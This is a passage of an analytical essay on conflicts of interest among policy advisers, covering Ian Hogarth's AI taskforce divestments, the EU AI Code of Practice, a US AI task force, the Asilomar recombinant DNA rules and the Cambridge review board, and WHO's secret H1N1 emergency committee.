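When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt co-founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and the commission's vice-chair and executive director joined him there. Fortune (2025) reported that he was still its chair and main funder four years later. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that Schmidt and his associates did much to shape the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making, and that his investments could benefit from it. EPIC had won two court rulings that made the commission obey open-government laws, but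 a private group can give Congress the same advice without obeying them.

### Ian Hogarth's divestments

Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI start-ups, published an essay in April 2023 calling for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". Two months later, British ministers appointed him to chair a new £100 million taskforce on the most capable models. He owned shares in Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would want to test.

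When the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth, it announced that he would give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. It did not publish a full account until 18 October 2024, 16 months later, according to its *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024).

That account lists four companies within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. Anthropic and Stability AI develop models. Conjecture works on AI safety and Lakera sells security tools for AI, so both might have gained customers if the taskforce had alarmed people. Hogarth sold his shares in all of them except Stability AI, and arranged not to profit personally from that holding. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI consultancy, although officials had not asked him to.

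The terms of sale were unusually strict. According to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), Hogarth received the June 2023 price for his shares, whatever they were worth when he sold them. This meant he could not profit from anything the taskforce did before he found a buyer. The sale ended up costing him a lot of money. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, more than 300 times as much, although later share issues would have diluted an early stake. Hogarth could not have known this when he agreed to sell, but he already thought AI would become enormously powerful, so he must have expected to give up something.

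He also agreed to recuse himself from purchases involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses. The agreement was weaker on his venture capital firm, Plural, where he remained a partner. He promised to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell companies within the taskforce's scope and to take no direct economic interest in those companies, but he could hold passive minority stakes through a pooled fund. He also stayed on the board of Oriole Networks, which makes optical networks for AI data centres. Oriole was outside the taskforce's scope, but a law that slowed data centre construction would probably have hurt it.

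### Whether the critics of the taskforce had a case

The campaign group The Citizens (2023) called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and complained that it included several effective altruists. Byline Times (2023) asked whether public money would benefit private companies. Both published in October 2023, when readers could find out that Hogarth had agreed to divest, but not which shares he had owned or the terms of the sale. If the government had published these details in June, his critics would have had to argue about the real gaps, such as the exception for pooled funds.

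The taskforce concentrated on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the government team it built to test those models became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth had published his fears about these risks before his appointment, while he still owned the shares, so money does not explain the taskforce's advice very well.

The critics had a better argument about the range of opinion. Computer Weekly reported that some of the taskforce's early researchers had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind. Others came from three organisations that study the risks of advanced AI: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. A team with that background will probably consider those risks more urgent than, say, biased hiring software. Selling shares would not change this, so a government that wants other opinions has to appoint people who hold them.

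Ministers could have chosen a chair with fewer financial ties, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an academic who shared many of Hogarth's fears and sat on the taskforce's advisory board. But they wanted someone who could quickly persuade researchers to leave well-paid jobs, and the taskforce reported that in 11 weeks it had assembled a team with more than 50 years of collective experience. Since Hogarth gave up most of the relevant interests, choosing someone else would have benefited the public little.

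Matt Clifford, an investor who helped build the taskforce, later had a conflict of interest that selling shares in 2023 could not have prevented. In 2026 he took a senior job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a British agency that funds research. His department thought recusal was enough. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a parliamentary committee asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to manage, and Clifford resigned from ARIA soon afterwards. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* stresses that nobody has accused him of anything improper. His move is not evidence that he favoured Anthropic in 2023, but officials who expect such offers may be reluctant to offend a future employer, and a register of shareholdings cannot show this reluctance.

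### The European Code and its company workshops

The European Union tried to keep the industry from drafting the Code of Practice for its AI Act. The Code was meant to explain how developers of general-purpose models could fulfil the duties that the Act put on them from August 2025. Developers do not have to sign the Code, but those that do can use it to show that they are complying with the law.

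Most of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs were academics or worked at research institutes. Bengio led the group on technical measures against serious risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on companies' internal governance. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultation.

The chairs had less of a conflict of interest than Schmidt's commission, but some had the same kind of ties to donors that evaluators have. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy funded. In June 2025, a month before the final text appeared, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI. Its backers included Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Strict safety rules would make such organisations more important, though none of them sells models.

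Companies influenced the Code mainly through consultation. Developers attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, called this privileged access and said it had weakened the Code. The Commission was partly following the AI Act, under which the AI Office may invite developers to participate in drawing up a code, whereas campaigners and academics "may support the process". The Commission also needed developers' support, because a voluntary code that none of them signed would be useless. Developers could therefore bargain by threatening not to sign.

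In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the Code as it then stood, because its requirements were unworkable. Google also complained that the draft went too far.

The next draft, in March, was milder in several places. The chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every developer of the most powerful models must assess to a list of optional ones. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The draft also changed "best" efforts to "reasonable" efforts for some copyright duties, and organisations of authors and publishers rejected it as too weak.

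The final text of the Code, published in July 2025, kept four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It requires outside evaluation of the most powerful models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has tried and failed to find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators gain customers from this requirement, and developers benefit from its exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

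Company pressure therefore probably did change the advice, even though no company employee chaired a working group. But the four remaining risks are also the ones that Bengio and many other safety researchers worry about most, so the shorter list may reflect the chairs' opinions as much as the lobbying. Notes of the company workshops would help to separate these explanations, because readers could compare each request with the next draft. The public can at least see what changed between drafts. Schmidt's commission published interim reports, but outsiders could not trace a clause from one version to the next and ask who had wanted it changed.

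The Commission had found a panel with enough knowledge and few commercial interests. But the chairs lacked information about how developers train and test their models, which only the developers could provide.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists as members Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

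All of them already held public office, but some came from the technology business. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helped fund Leading the Future, and Vance was a venture capitalist. The criminal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to the vice-president or to the president, who receives the task force's advice.

Michael's interests are the best documented. In an agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025), he promised to sell his shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies within 90 days of his confirmation. He could keep his shares in Perplexity, an AI search company on whose board he had served, and Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, if he recused himself from matters that would directly affect either company. Ethics officials accepted this for Cerebras because they thought recusal would not substantially limit his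 work at the Pentagon.

They made that judgement in March 2025, a year and a half before Trump gave Michael a role in government-wide AI policy. Rules on exporting chips or approving models could affect Cerebras and Perplexity far more often than the Pentagon's research programmes do. If Michael still owns the shares, officials should reconsider whether recusal is enough.

The agreement does not name xAI, in which Emil Michael also had a stake. On 18 December 2025 he received a certificate that allowed him to sell it, and four days later the Pentagon announced a deal to use xAI's models. He later sold the stake for $24 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. Such certificates let officials postpone the tax on a forced sale, so he had an ordinary reason to wait for one before selling. That does not explain why he still owned the stake seven months after taking office. The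 dates alone do not show that he took part in the decision about xAI, which the law would have forbidden without a waiver.

Michael also led the public campaign to exclude Anthropic from government work. Gizmodo, citing The Lever, reported that he owned $2 million to $10 million of stock in Perplexity, which it described as Anthropic's rival. The stock is a doubtful motive, because Perplexity has also sold its customers access to Anthropic's models and could lose from an attack on Anthropic. His shares make his role look worse, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wanted to punish Anthropic, so the government might well have done the same if Michael had owned no shares.

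American law also allows officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest if they get a waiver. David Sacks, Trump's earlier AI adviser, had waivers, which the government published. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he told critics he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of technology investments at a substantial cost to himself. A published waiver doesn't remove the interest, but the public can learn more from it than from Schmidt's secret form.

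The government could get technical advice from people with less at stake. The staff of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, study frontier models, and federal ethics rules limit what they may own. But Trump seems to have chosen the task force's members for their authority over agencies rather than their knowledge of AI, and a panel of scientists could not replace them in that role. Michael has already threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. His promise to stay out of certain matters is public, but if the task force recommends such a measure, only a published list of recusals would show whether he kept it.

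## Genetic engineering: scientists who wrote their own rules

The molecular biologists who wrote the first safety rules for genetic engineering had a stake in the outcome, because the rules would govern their own research. They could not give up that stake the way a government adviser can sell shares before taking up a post. In 1974 they agreed to suspend the experiments that worried them most. The next year they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume them, and in 1976 the federal government issued rules based largely on their conclusions.

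### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists found proteins that cut DNA and leave "sticky" ends, so that pieces from any two species will join. A researcher could put the combined DNA into a bacterium, which copied the DNA every time it divided.

The usual bacterium was *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including a few that cause disease. A laboratory worker might therefore swallow an altered strain, carry it home and spread it. Such an accident was easy to imagine because researchers still moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with a cotton plug to protect their mouths. That detail comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much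 American medical research.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg gave up that part of the plan. He continued with the experiment that interested him more, which put bacterial genes into the virus. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that this work contributed to Berg's Nobel Prize, so he lost little by making this first sacrifice.

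Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) went further in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, written for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. They called on scientists throughout the world to join a moratorium on two types of experiment. The first type would make bacteria resistant to more antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The 11 signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting.

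They had no power to enforce any of this, but researchers everywhere observed the seven-month moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### What they stood to gain and lose

The biologists lost months of work in a field where the first person to publish gets the credit. Because they all stopped together, none of them fell behind the others, and AI developers would gain the same protection from a joint slowdown. But unlike AI developers, the biologists had no customers who would keep paying them during the pause.

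Some of the scientists had commercial prospects. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, who both signed the letter, had developed a method of copying genes in bacteria. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium, because American law allowed only a year after publication to file. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. These interests cannot explain why the two men supported a pause, since it could only delay the profits.

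Cohen signed for a more specific reason, which shows how scientists who regulate their own field also regulate their rivals. According to an account that Fredrickson repeats, Cohen learned that Berg's committee included no specialist in plasmids, the small rings of DNA that he worked on. He feared that the committee would restrict his research in particular and threatened to publish his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's.

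The biologists also wanted to keep legislators out. At Asilomar, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg said he worried about strict proposals "crystallizing into legislation". On the last evening, a panel of lawyers described how injured people might sue and which agencies might take control. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the work themselves.

The scientists' call for a pause deserves more trust than their decision to end it, because the pause went against nearly all their interests, except perhaps the wish to act before Congress did. Ending it under their own rules served their interests well, so that decision most needed outside review.

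### Who came to Asilomar, and what they left out

About 150 people attended the conference from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg asked for suggestions but chose the guests himself. Nearly all were leading molecular biologists, and a few worked for companies, including Merck, General Electric and the drugmaker Searle. Four lawyers and 16 journalists also came, and the journalists promised to publish nothing until the conference ended.

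Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists and activists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The participants never formally discussed it. Berg had invited one of the signatories, Jonathan Beckwith, who did not attend. Another member of the group, Jonathan King, later told an interviewer that one left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

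The organisers also invited few people who knew about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British doctor who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience of handling organisms that could cause such outbreaks. Most admitted they had too little. Specialists in infection already had evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. Their absence probably made the rules stricter than necessary, a mistake that didn't favour the scientists who were invited.

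The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. One of them, David Baltimore, told the opening session that the technology might be the most potent yet for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with the question. A working group had asked for an international treaty against genetically altered weapons, and the organisers left the request out of their final statement. The omission mattered because, as Cobb points out, the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union had signed it and continued the programme anyway, so a request from 150 biologists would be unlikely to have stopped it.

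The conference also left out the ethics of altering human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, describes how public debate shifted after Asilomar from that subject to laboratory accidents and who should regulate research. Twenty-five years later, one of the few non-scientists who had attended reunited many of the conference's leaders. They agreed that it had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately limited it to safety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). That is a fair defence of the agenda, since a meeting of three and a half days could not have settled the future of human heredity, but it does not justify treating the agreement as an answer to the questions left out.

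Even the agreement on safety was hurried. The organisers wrote their statement overnight and had to get it approved before lunch. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Lederberg and James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium. Anderson later said he had voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

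### From the conference to federal rules

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should resume behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. Physical barriers ranged from a ban on eating in the laboratory to airlocks and compulsory showers. Biological barriers were weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, would still have to wait.

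Combining the two barriers works because their small chances of failure multiply. If one bacterium in a million escapes from the laboratory and one in 100 million of those survives outside, one in 100 trillion gets past both barriers, provided they are independent. A small flask might hold 10 billion bacteria, so the chance that any survive outside is about 1 in 10,000. A 10-litre tank might hold 10 trillion, which raises the chance to about 1 in 10. These invented figures show why the statement also deferred work with more than 10 litres of culture if the altered DNA could make harmful products.

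The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. No elected body had debated it. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate. He said they were making public policy in private, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

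Kennedy's complaint was about authority and would have applied even to scientists with no stake in the research. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) added a complaint about interests. It said that most members of the NIH committee that drafted the permanent guidelines were already using recombinant DNA or planning to, and that some of the committee's advisers had direct commercial interests in it. Park and Thacher were writing in the magazine of Science for the People and were hardly neutral. But Sidney Udenfriend, a committee member who directed a drug company's research institute, helped make their case when he warned that letting communities decide about biological hazards would start "brush fires".

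NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4, with P4 the most secure. They also graded weakened bacteria from EK1 to EK3. The guidelines bound researchers who had NIH grants but not private companies.

### A city appoints its own panel

On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a P3 laboratory. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 to ask for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments in the city, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also asked for a review board, and the halt lasted until the board finished its work.

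The city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose the board in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others had wanted a panel of scientists. He rejected this because the scientists were the ones who disagreed, and because he saw a problem in letting people with "a self interest in experimentation" control it.

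He appointed nine residents instead. They included a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and an infectious disease doctor. None did recombinant DNA research. The city's health commissioner, whom the board was supposed to advise, chaired it but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

The board sat for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony. Its witnesses included NIH officials, well-known supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. It could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and ask for reports from the universities' own safety committees. Sheldon Krimsky, a member of the board, later wrote that many assurances of safety rested on analogy and evolutionary theory instead of tests. Opposing witnesses made this easier to notice, since laypeople who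 hear only one side may not know which assumption to question.

In December 1976 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council made these rules law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. The table compares the NIH guidelines with the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977).

| | NIH guidelines | Cambridge ordinance |
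|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH grants | Everyone working in the city |
| P3 experiments | Some could use ordinary laboratory strains | All had to use weakened strains, EK2 or better |
| P4 experiments | Allowed | Banned |
| Each institution's safety committee | Required | Had to include a technician and an outsider approved by the city |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure |
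| Later relaxation by NIH | Took effect at once | Needed approval from a city committee |

The ordinance also required institutions to test their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and to try to find out whether altered strains were surviving in workers' intestines. Harvard had planned only a P3 laboratory, so the ban on P4 work had little effect on it. Its biologists could do most of what NIH allowed, with more testing and paperwork. Decades later, the city still required researchers to follow the NIH guidelines (City of Cambridge, *Recombinant DNA Technology*, 2022).

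### What the panel added

The board's most practical addition was to cover private companies. Biologists had been thinking about university laboratories and had left out companies, which would eventually grow some of the largest cultures. The board's members, who had no laboratories, noticed the gap and also urged the federal government to close it nationally.

The review also made the rules easier to accept. The council had split 5–4 over the temporary halt but was unanimous on the final ordinance. Those votes were on different questions, but the scientists' reactions support the same conclusion. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board's work impressed both George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Wald praised the board's "sober judgement" even though it had recommended allowing the research he wanted to stop.

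The ordinance had a better claim to normative legitimacy too, because elected councillors had passed it and could repeal it. On Estlund's account, the biologists' knowledge did not give them authority over others, however good their rules were. The ordinance's claim was still incomplete, because the council represented only Cambridge and an epidemic would have spread beyond the city.

The board's agreement with the scientists is some evidence that self-interest had not badly weakened the technical rules. Its members had no research to protect and seem to have been willing to doubt Harvard. Still, they depended on experts for their facts and started from the NIH text. Park and Thacher argue that the board's assignment, which covered only immediate risks to public health, kept it from asking who would profit from genetic engineering or whether society needed it. A panel with a broader assignment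 might have moved further from the scientists' position. The board wrote that decisions about such risks "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

The Cambridge hearings have since become a model of public participation in science and the subject of a play, according to *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (LeMoult, 2026). Cambridge had the unusual advantages of eminent scientists on both sides who were willing to testify and a city manager who wanted an independent board.

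### What fifty years have settled

Defenders of Asilomar point out that none of the imagined epidemics happened, and that scientists relaxed the rules as they learned more. Fredrickson was responsible for the NIH guidelines and had every reason to cite the absence of epidemics, but he refuses to. He thinks people should judge the conference by what its participants could have known in 1975. The safety record is also ambiguous, because it would look the same whether the rules prevented a disaster or there was never one to prevent.

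The relaxation of the rules is better evidence. NIH made no substantial change until the end of 1978, a year after a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had dismissed the fear that K-12 could become a dangerous germ. Looser rules suited the biologists, which may be a reason to discount their change of mind, but much of the case came from specialists in infection and from experiments in which volunteers swallowed K-12 and researchers tracked how long it survived. Other laboratories could repeat those experiments without trusting anyone's motives.

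Some of the scientists came to regret speaking up. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and in 1977, with Congress considering bills to control the research, Berg told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous" (Distillations quotes both). Their regret counts against the theory that the warning was a tactic to avoid legislation, though Congress passed none of the bills. It also suggests that treating every warning as a bid for power may lead the next group of scientists to keep quiet.

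Critics object to how Asilomar assigned authority over the rules, whether or not anyone fell ill. In *Taking responsibility*, an anniversary article in *Science*, Hurlbut (2025) sees Asilomar's legacy as its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its particular rules. On this view, the biologists settled who would decide while they seemed to be settling how to handle bacteria. *CRISPR Democracy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objects to using Asilomar as the model for decisions about editing human genes, which it says should be accountable to humanity as a whole. No existing institution could easily provide that accountability, but the objection to leaving the choice to gene editors still stands.

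The history of genetically modified crops gives the critics their best example. The biologists at Asilomar avoided ecological questions by keeping altered organisms in the laboratory. According to The Guardian's *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* (2015), scientists on the NIH committee tried a few years later to lift the ban on releasing such organisms without asking for a study of the environmental effects, because they considered the matter purely technical. The public argument over modified crops has continued ever since. A wider debate in 1975 might not have prevented it, since people also object to the crops for largely unrelated reasons, such as the power of seed companies.

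Scientists have since invited a wider range of people to such meetings. In November 2025, 70 people met at Asilomar to discuss neural organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) lists ethicists, patient advocates and policymakers among the participants. The two organisers were a legal scholar and a neuroscientist who uses organoids in his own research.

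## The 2009 influenza pandemic: secret advisers with company ties

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, declared an influenza pandemic on the advice of a committee. WHO refused to name the committee's members, whereas the biologists who proposed the first limits on genetic engineering had signed their proposals. Several committee members had ties to companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. A later review found no sign that the companies had influenced the decision, but for more than a year the public had to trust WHO that they had not.

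### From a new virus to a declared pandemic

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", was spreading in Mexico and the United States. On 25 April WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, consulted an Emergency Committee by telephone and declared an international emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 194 countries, the committee only advises the director-general, who makes the decision. This chronology comes from WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine.

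WHO used a six-phase scale to describe how far a new flu virus had spread. Phase 6, a pandemic, meant sustained spread in at least two of WHO's world regions. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Two days later the committee unanimously advised moving to phase 6, and Chan declared a pandemic. She said she expected it to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days.

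The declaration was worth a lot of money to vaccine makers. Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with them, many in 2006 and 2007 after a bird flu scare, and these took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Governments had good reason to order early, because a vaccine takes months to make and a government that waits for deaths to mount will get its supply after others. But the contracts also made a scientific classification the trigger for vaccine purchases. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, cites a JP Morgan estimate that the vaccines would earn their makers $7 billion to $10 billion.

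WHO made matters worse in early May 2009, when it removed from its website, without explanation, a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". A month later it declared a pandemic that was killing relatively few people, and critics concluded that it had made pandemics easier to declare. WHO (2010) replied that the phrase had never been part of its formal definition, which depended only on spread. Fineberg's committee accepted this, but thought the unexplained change had invited suspicion.

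### Who wrote the advice to stockpile drugs

A year after the declaration, Cohen and Carter (2010) published *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, a joint investigation by the medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Their best evidence concerned guidelines that WHO published in 2004, which resulted from a 2002 meeting of flu experts it had called in Geneva to plan for a pandemic. In them, WHO advised countries that were considering antiviral drugs to stockpile them in advance, because supplies were very limited. Many governments bought Roche's oseltamivir (Tamiflu) or GlaxoSmithKline's zanamivir (Relenza).

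Fred Hayden, who wrote the section on antivirals, confirmed to Cohen and Carter that Roche was paying him for lectures and consulting when he wrote it and when WHO published it. GlaxoSmithKline had also paid him until 2002. Arnold Monto, who wrote the section on vaccines, had declared fees and research money from both companies. Karl Nicholson, who wrote a third section, had declared travel money and fees from both, though he said his financial ties to Roche had ended in 2001.

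None of this appeared in the guidelines, although Monto and Nicholson had disclosed their ties in medical journals, including in Nicholson's 2003 paper in *The Lancet*. The experts told Cohen and Carter that WHO required declaration forms from people who attended its meetings, so WHO had the information but did not pass it on to the health ministers who read its advice and were about to spend public money. When the journalists asked to see the forms, Chan's office refused. WHO later said that it had reviewed them all and regretted the "oversight" of not publishing a summary, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010).

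Cohen and Carter established that the authors had interests, but Medical Xpress (2010) pointed out that the journalists had no direct evidence that those interests had changed the advice. An expert who took no fees might well have written something similar, since a vaccine would arrive months after the virus and these were the newest drugs available in the meantime. Michael Elashoff, a former statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, told the journalists that the agency's advisory committee had voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir. He said managers approved it anyway because they would feel better with something on the market in case of a pandemic. If he is right, officials who were not allowed to take fees from drug companies made a similar decision on thin evidence.

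A disinterested author might still have questioned that evidence more closely. In 2003 Hayden was a main author of a Roche-sponsored study which reported that oseltamivir reduced hospital admissions from flu by 60%. Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, could not verify this figure in 2009. After a long struggle they obtained the full trial reports, and in 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, with no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers dispute the conclusion about hospital admissions. Hayden would have had a reason to trust his own study even if Roche had never paid him a fee, so governments needed to know about more than the fees.

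### Why WHO kept the committee secret

WHO said that it withheld the names of the Emergency Committee's members to protect them from pressure. During the 2003 epidemic of SARS, another respiratory disease, it had seen how much a health agency's announcements could affect trade and travel, and it feared that companies and governments would lobby the experts. It normally published advisers' names after they finished their work. For a group that meets once, this means a delay of a day or two, but the Emergency Committee sat for more than 15 months.

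John Mackenzie, the committee's chairman, defended keeping the other members' names secret. He had advised WHO during SARS and remembered pressure from drug companies, diagnostic test makers and worried countries. His was the only name WHO had made public, and he told the review that nobody had approached him, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). He meant this to support secrecy, but it could equally suggest that WHO had exaggerated the danger of publishing the other names.

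The secrecy was also incomplete. Cohen and Carter identified three more members, including Monto, whose online biography mentioned the post. A drug company with contacts in the field could presumably have identified members too. WHO did publish the names of its standing advisers on vaccines. Their chairman, David Salisbury, said that journalists had personally abused these advisers for decisions the secret committee had made.

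WHO did not release the names until August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. Five of the 15 members and one outside adviser had declared interests. The table summarises them, based on WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*.

| Expert | Declared interest | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Monto | Past and current consulting for GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, under $10,000 each; a grant for a vaccine trial | Monto, and his university research unit |
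| Nancy Cox | Industry support for vaccine research and virus work | Her unit at a US government agency |
| John Wood | Contract research for vaccine makers | His unit at a British public laboratory |
| Maria Zambon | Contract work for vaccine makers | Her laboratory at a British public agency |
| Claude Thibeault | Medical adviser to the airlines' trade association | Not stated |
| Neil Ferguson (outside adviser) | Consulting for Roche, Novartis and GlaxoSmithKline until 2007 | Ferguson |

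Only Monto had declared current personal consulting for drug companies. WHO decided that none of the interests justified excluding anyone, even partially. That decision is easier to accept for a laboratory that tests vaccines under contract as part of its public duties than for Monto, who had consulted for five manufacturers. WHO could have asked him to give evidence and then leave before the committee discussed phase 6.

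Thibeault's interest attracted less attention, although the committee's advice not to close borders or restrict travel suited airlines. The advice was reasonable, since the virus had already spread too far to contain, but critics who looked only for links to vaccine makers would have missed Thibeault's interest.

Because WHO did not publish the list in June 2009, anyone who distrusted drug companies had reason to discount the advice of all 15 members. With the list, a sceptic could have set aside the five members with interests and seen that the others also supported the declaration.

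### The Council of Europe's criticism

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, took up the matter after Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, proposed a motion titled "Faked pandemics". Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, wrote its report, in which he criticised WHO for refusing to name its advisers and accused it of greatly exaggerating the threat. The parliamentary assembly adopted a resolution based on his report in June 2010 by 60 votes to one, with one abstention, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010).

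PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the text of that resolution, criticizes wasted public money and unjustified fear. It says that secrecy had raised concerns about companies' possible influence, but not that companies had bought the decision. It asks health authorities to publish every expert's declaration of interests and to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest from sensitive decisions. It also suggests a public fund for independent research and advice, which drug companies might have to pay into.

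Flynn's best example of waste was France, which ordered 94 million doses and managed to cancel 50 million. By March 2010 only 5.7 million people there had received the vaccine. The total cost was €365 million, or about €64 per person vaccinated. Poland bought no large stocks. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, said the companies wanted two to three times the price of seasonal vaccine and expected the government to accept responsibility for side effects. Poland's refusal shows that WHO's declaration did not oblige a government to buy vaccine unless it had already signed a contract.

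Flynn was right to criticize the secrecy, but his charge of exaggeration relied heavily on hindsight. Governments had to order vaccine in mid-2009, when doctors in Mexico were seeing young adults die. Of 899 patients in hospital there that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. A government that ordered too little vaccine and then faced a severe second wave could not have obtained more in time.

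Nicholson told Cohen and Carter that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could deprive WHO of important new information, some of which only companies and their consultants have. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug promotion at the University of British Columbia, proposed that WHO consult such experts but keep them off any committee that makes decisions. WHO would then still have access to most of what they know, provided that the committee members could judge it.

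### What the Fineberg review found

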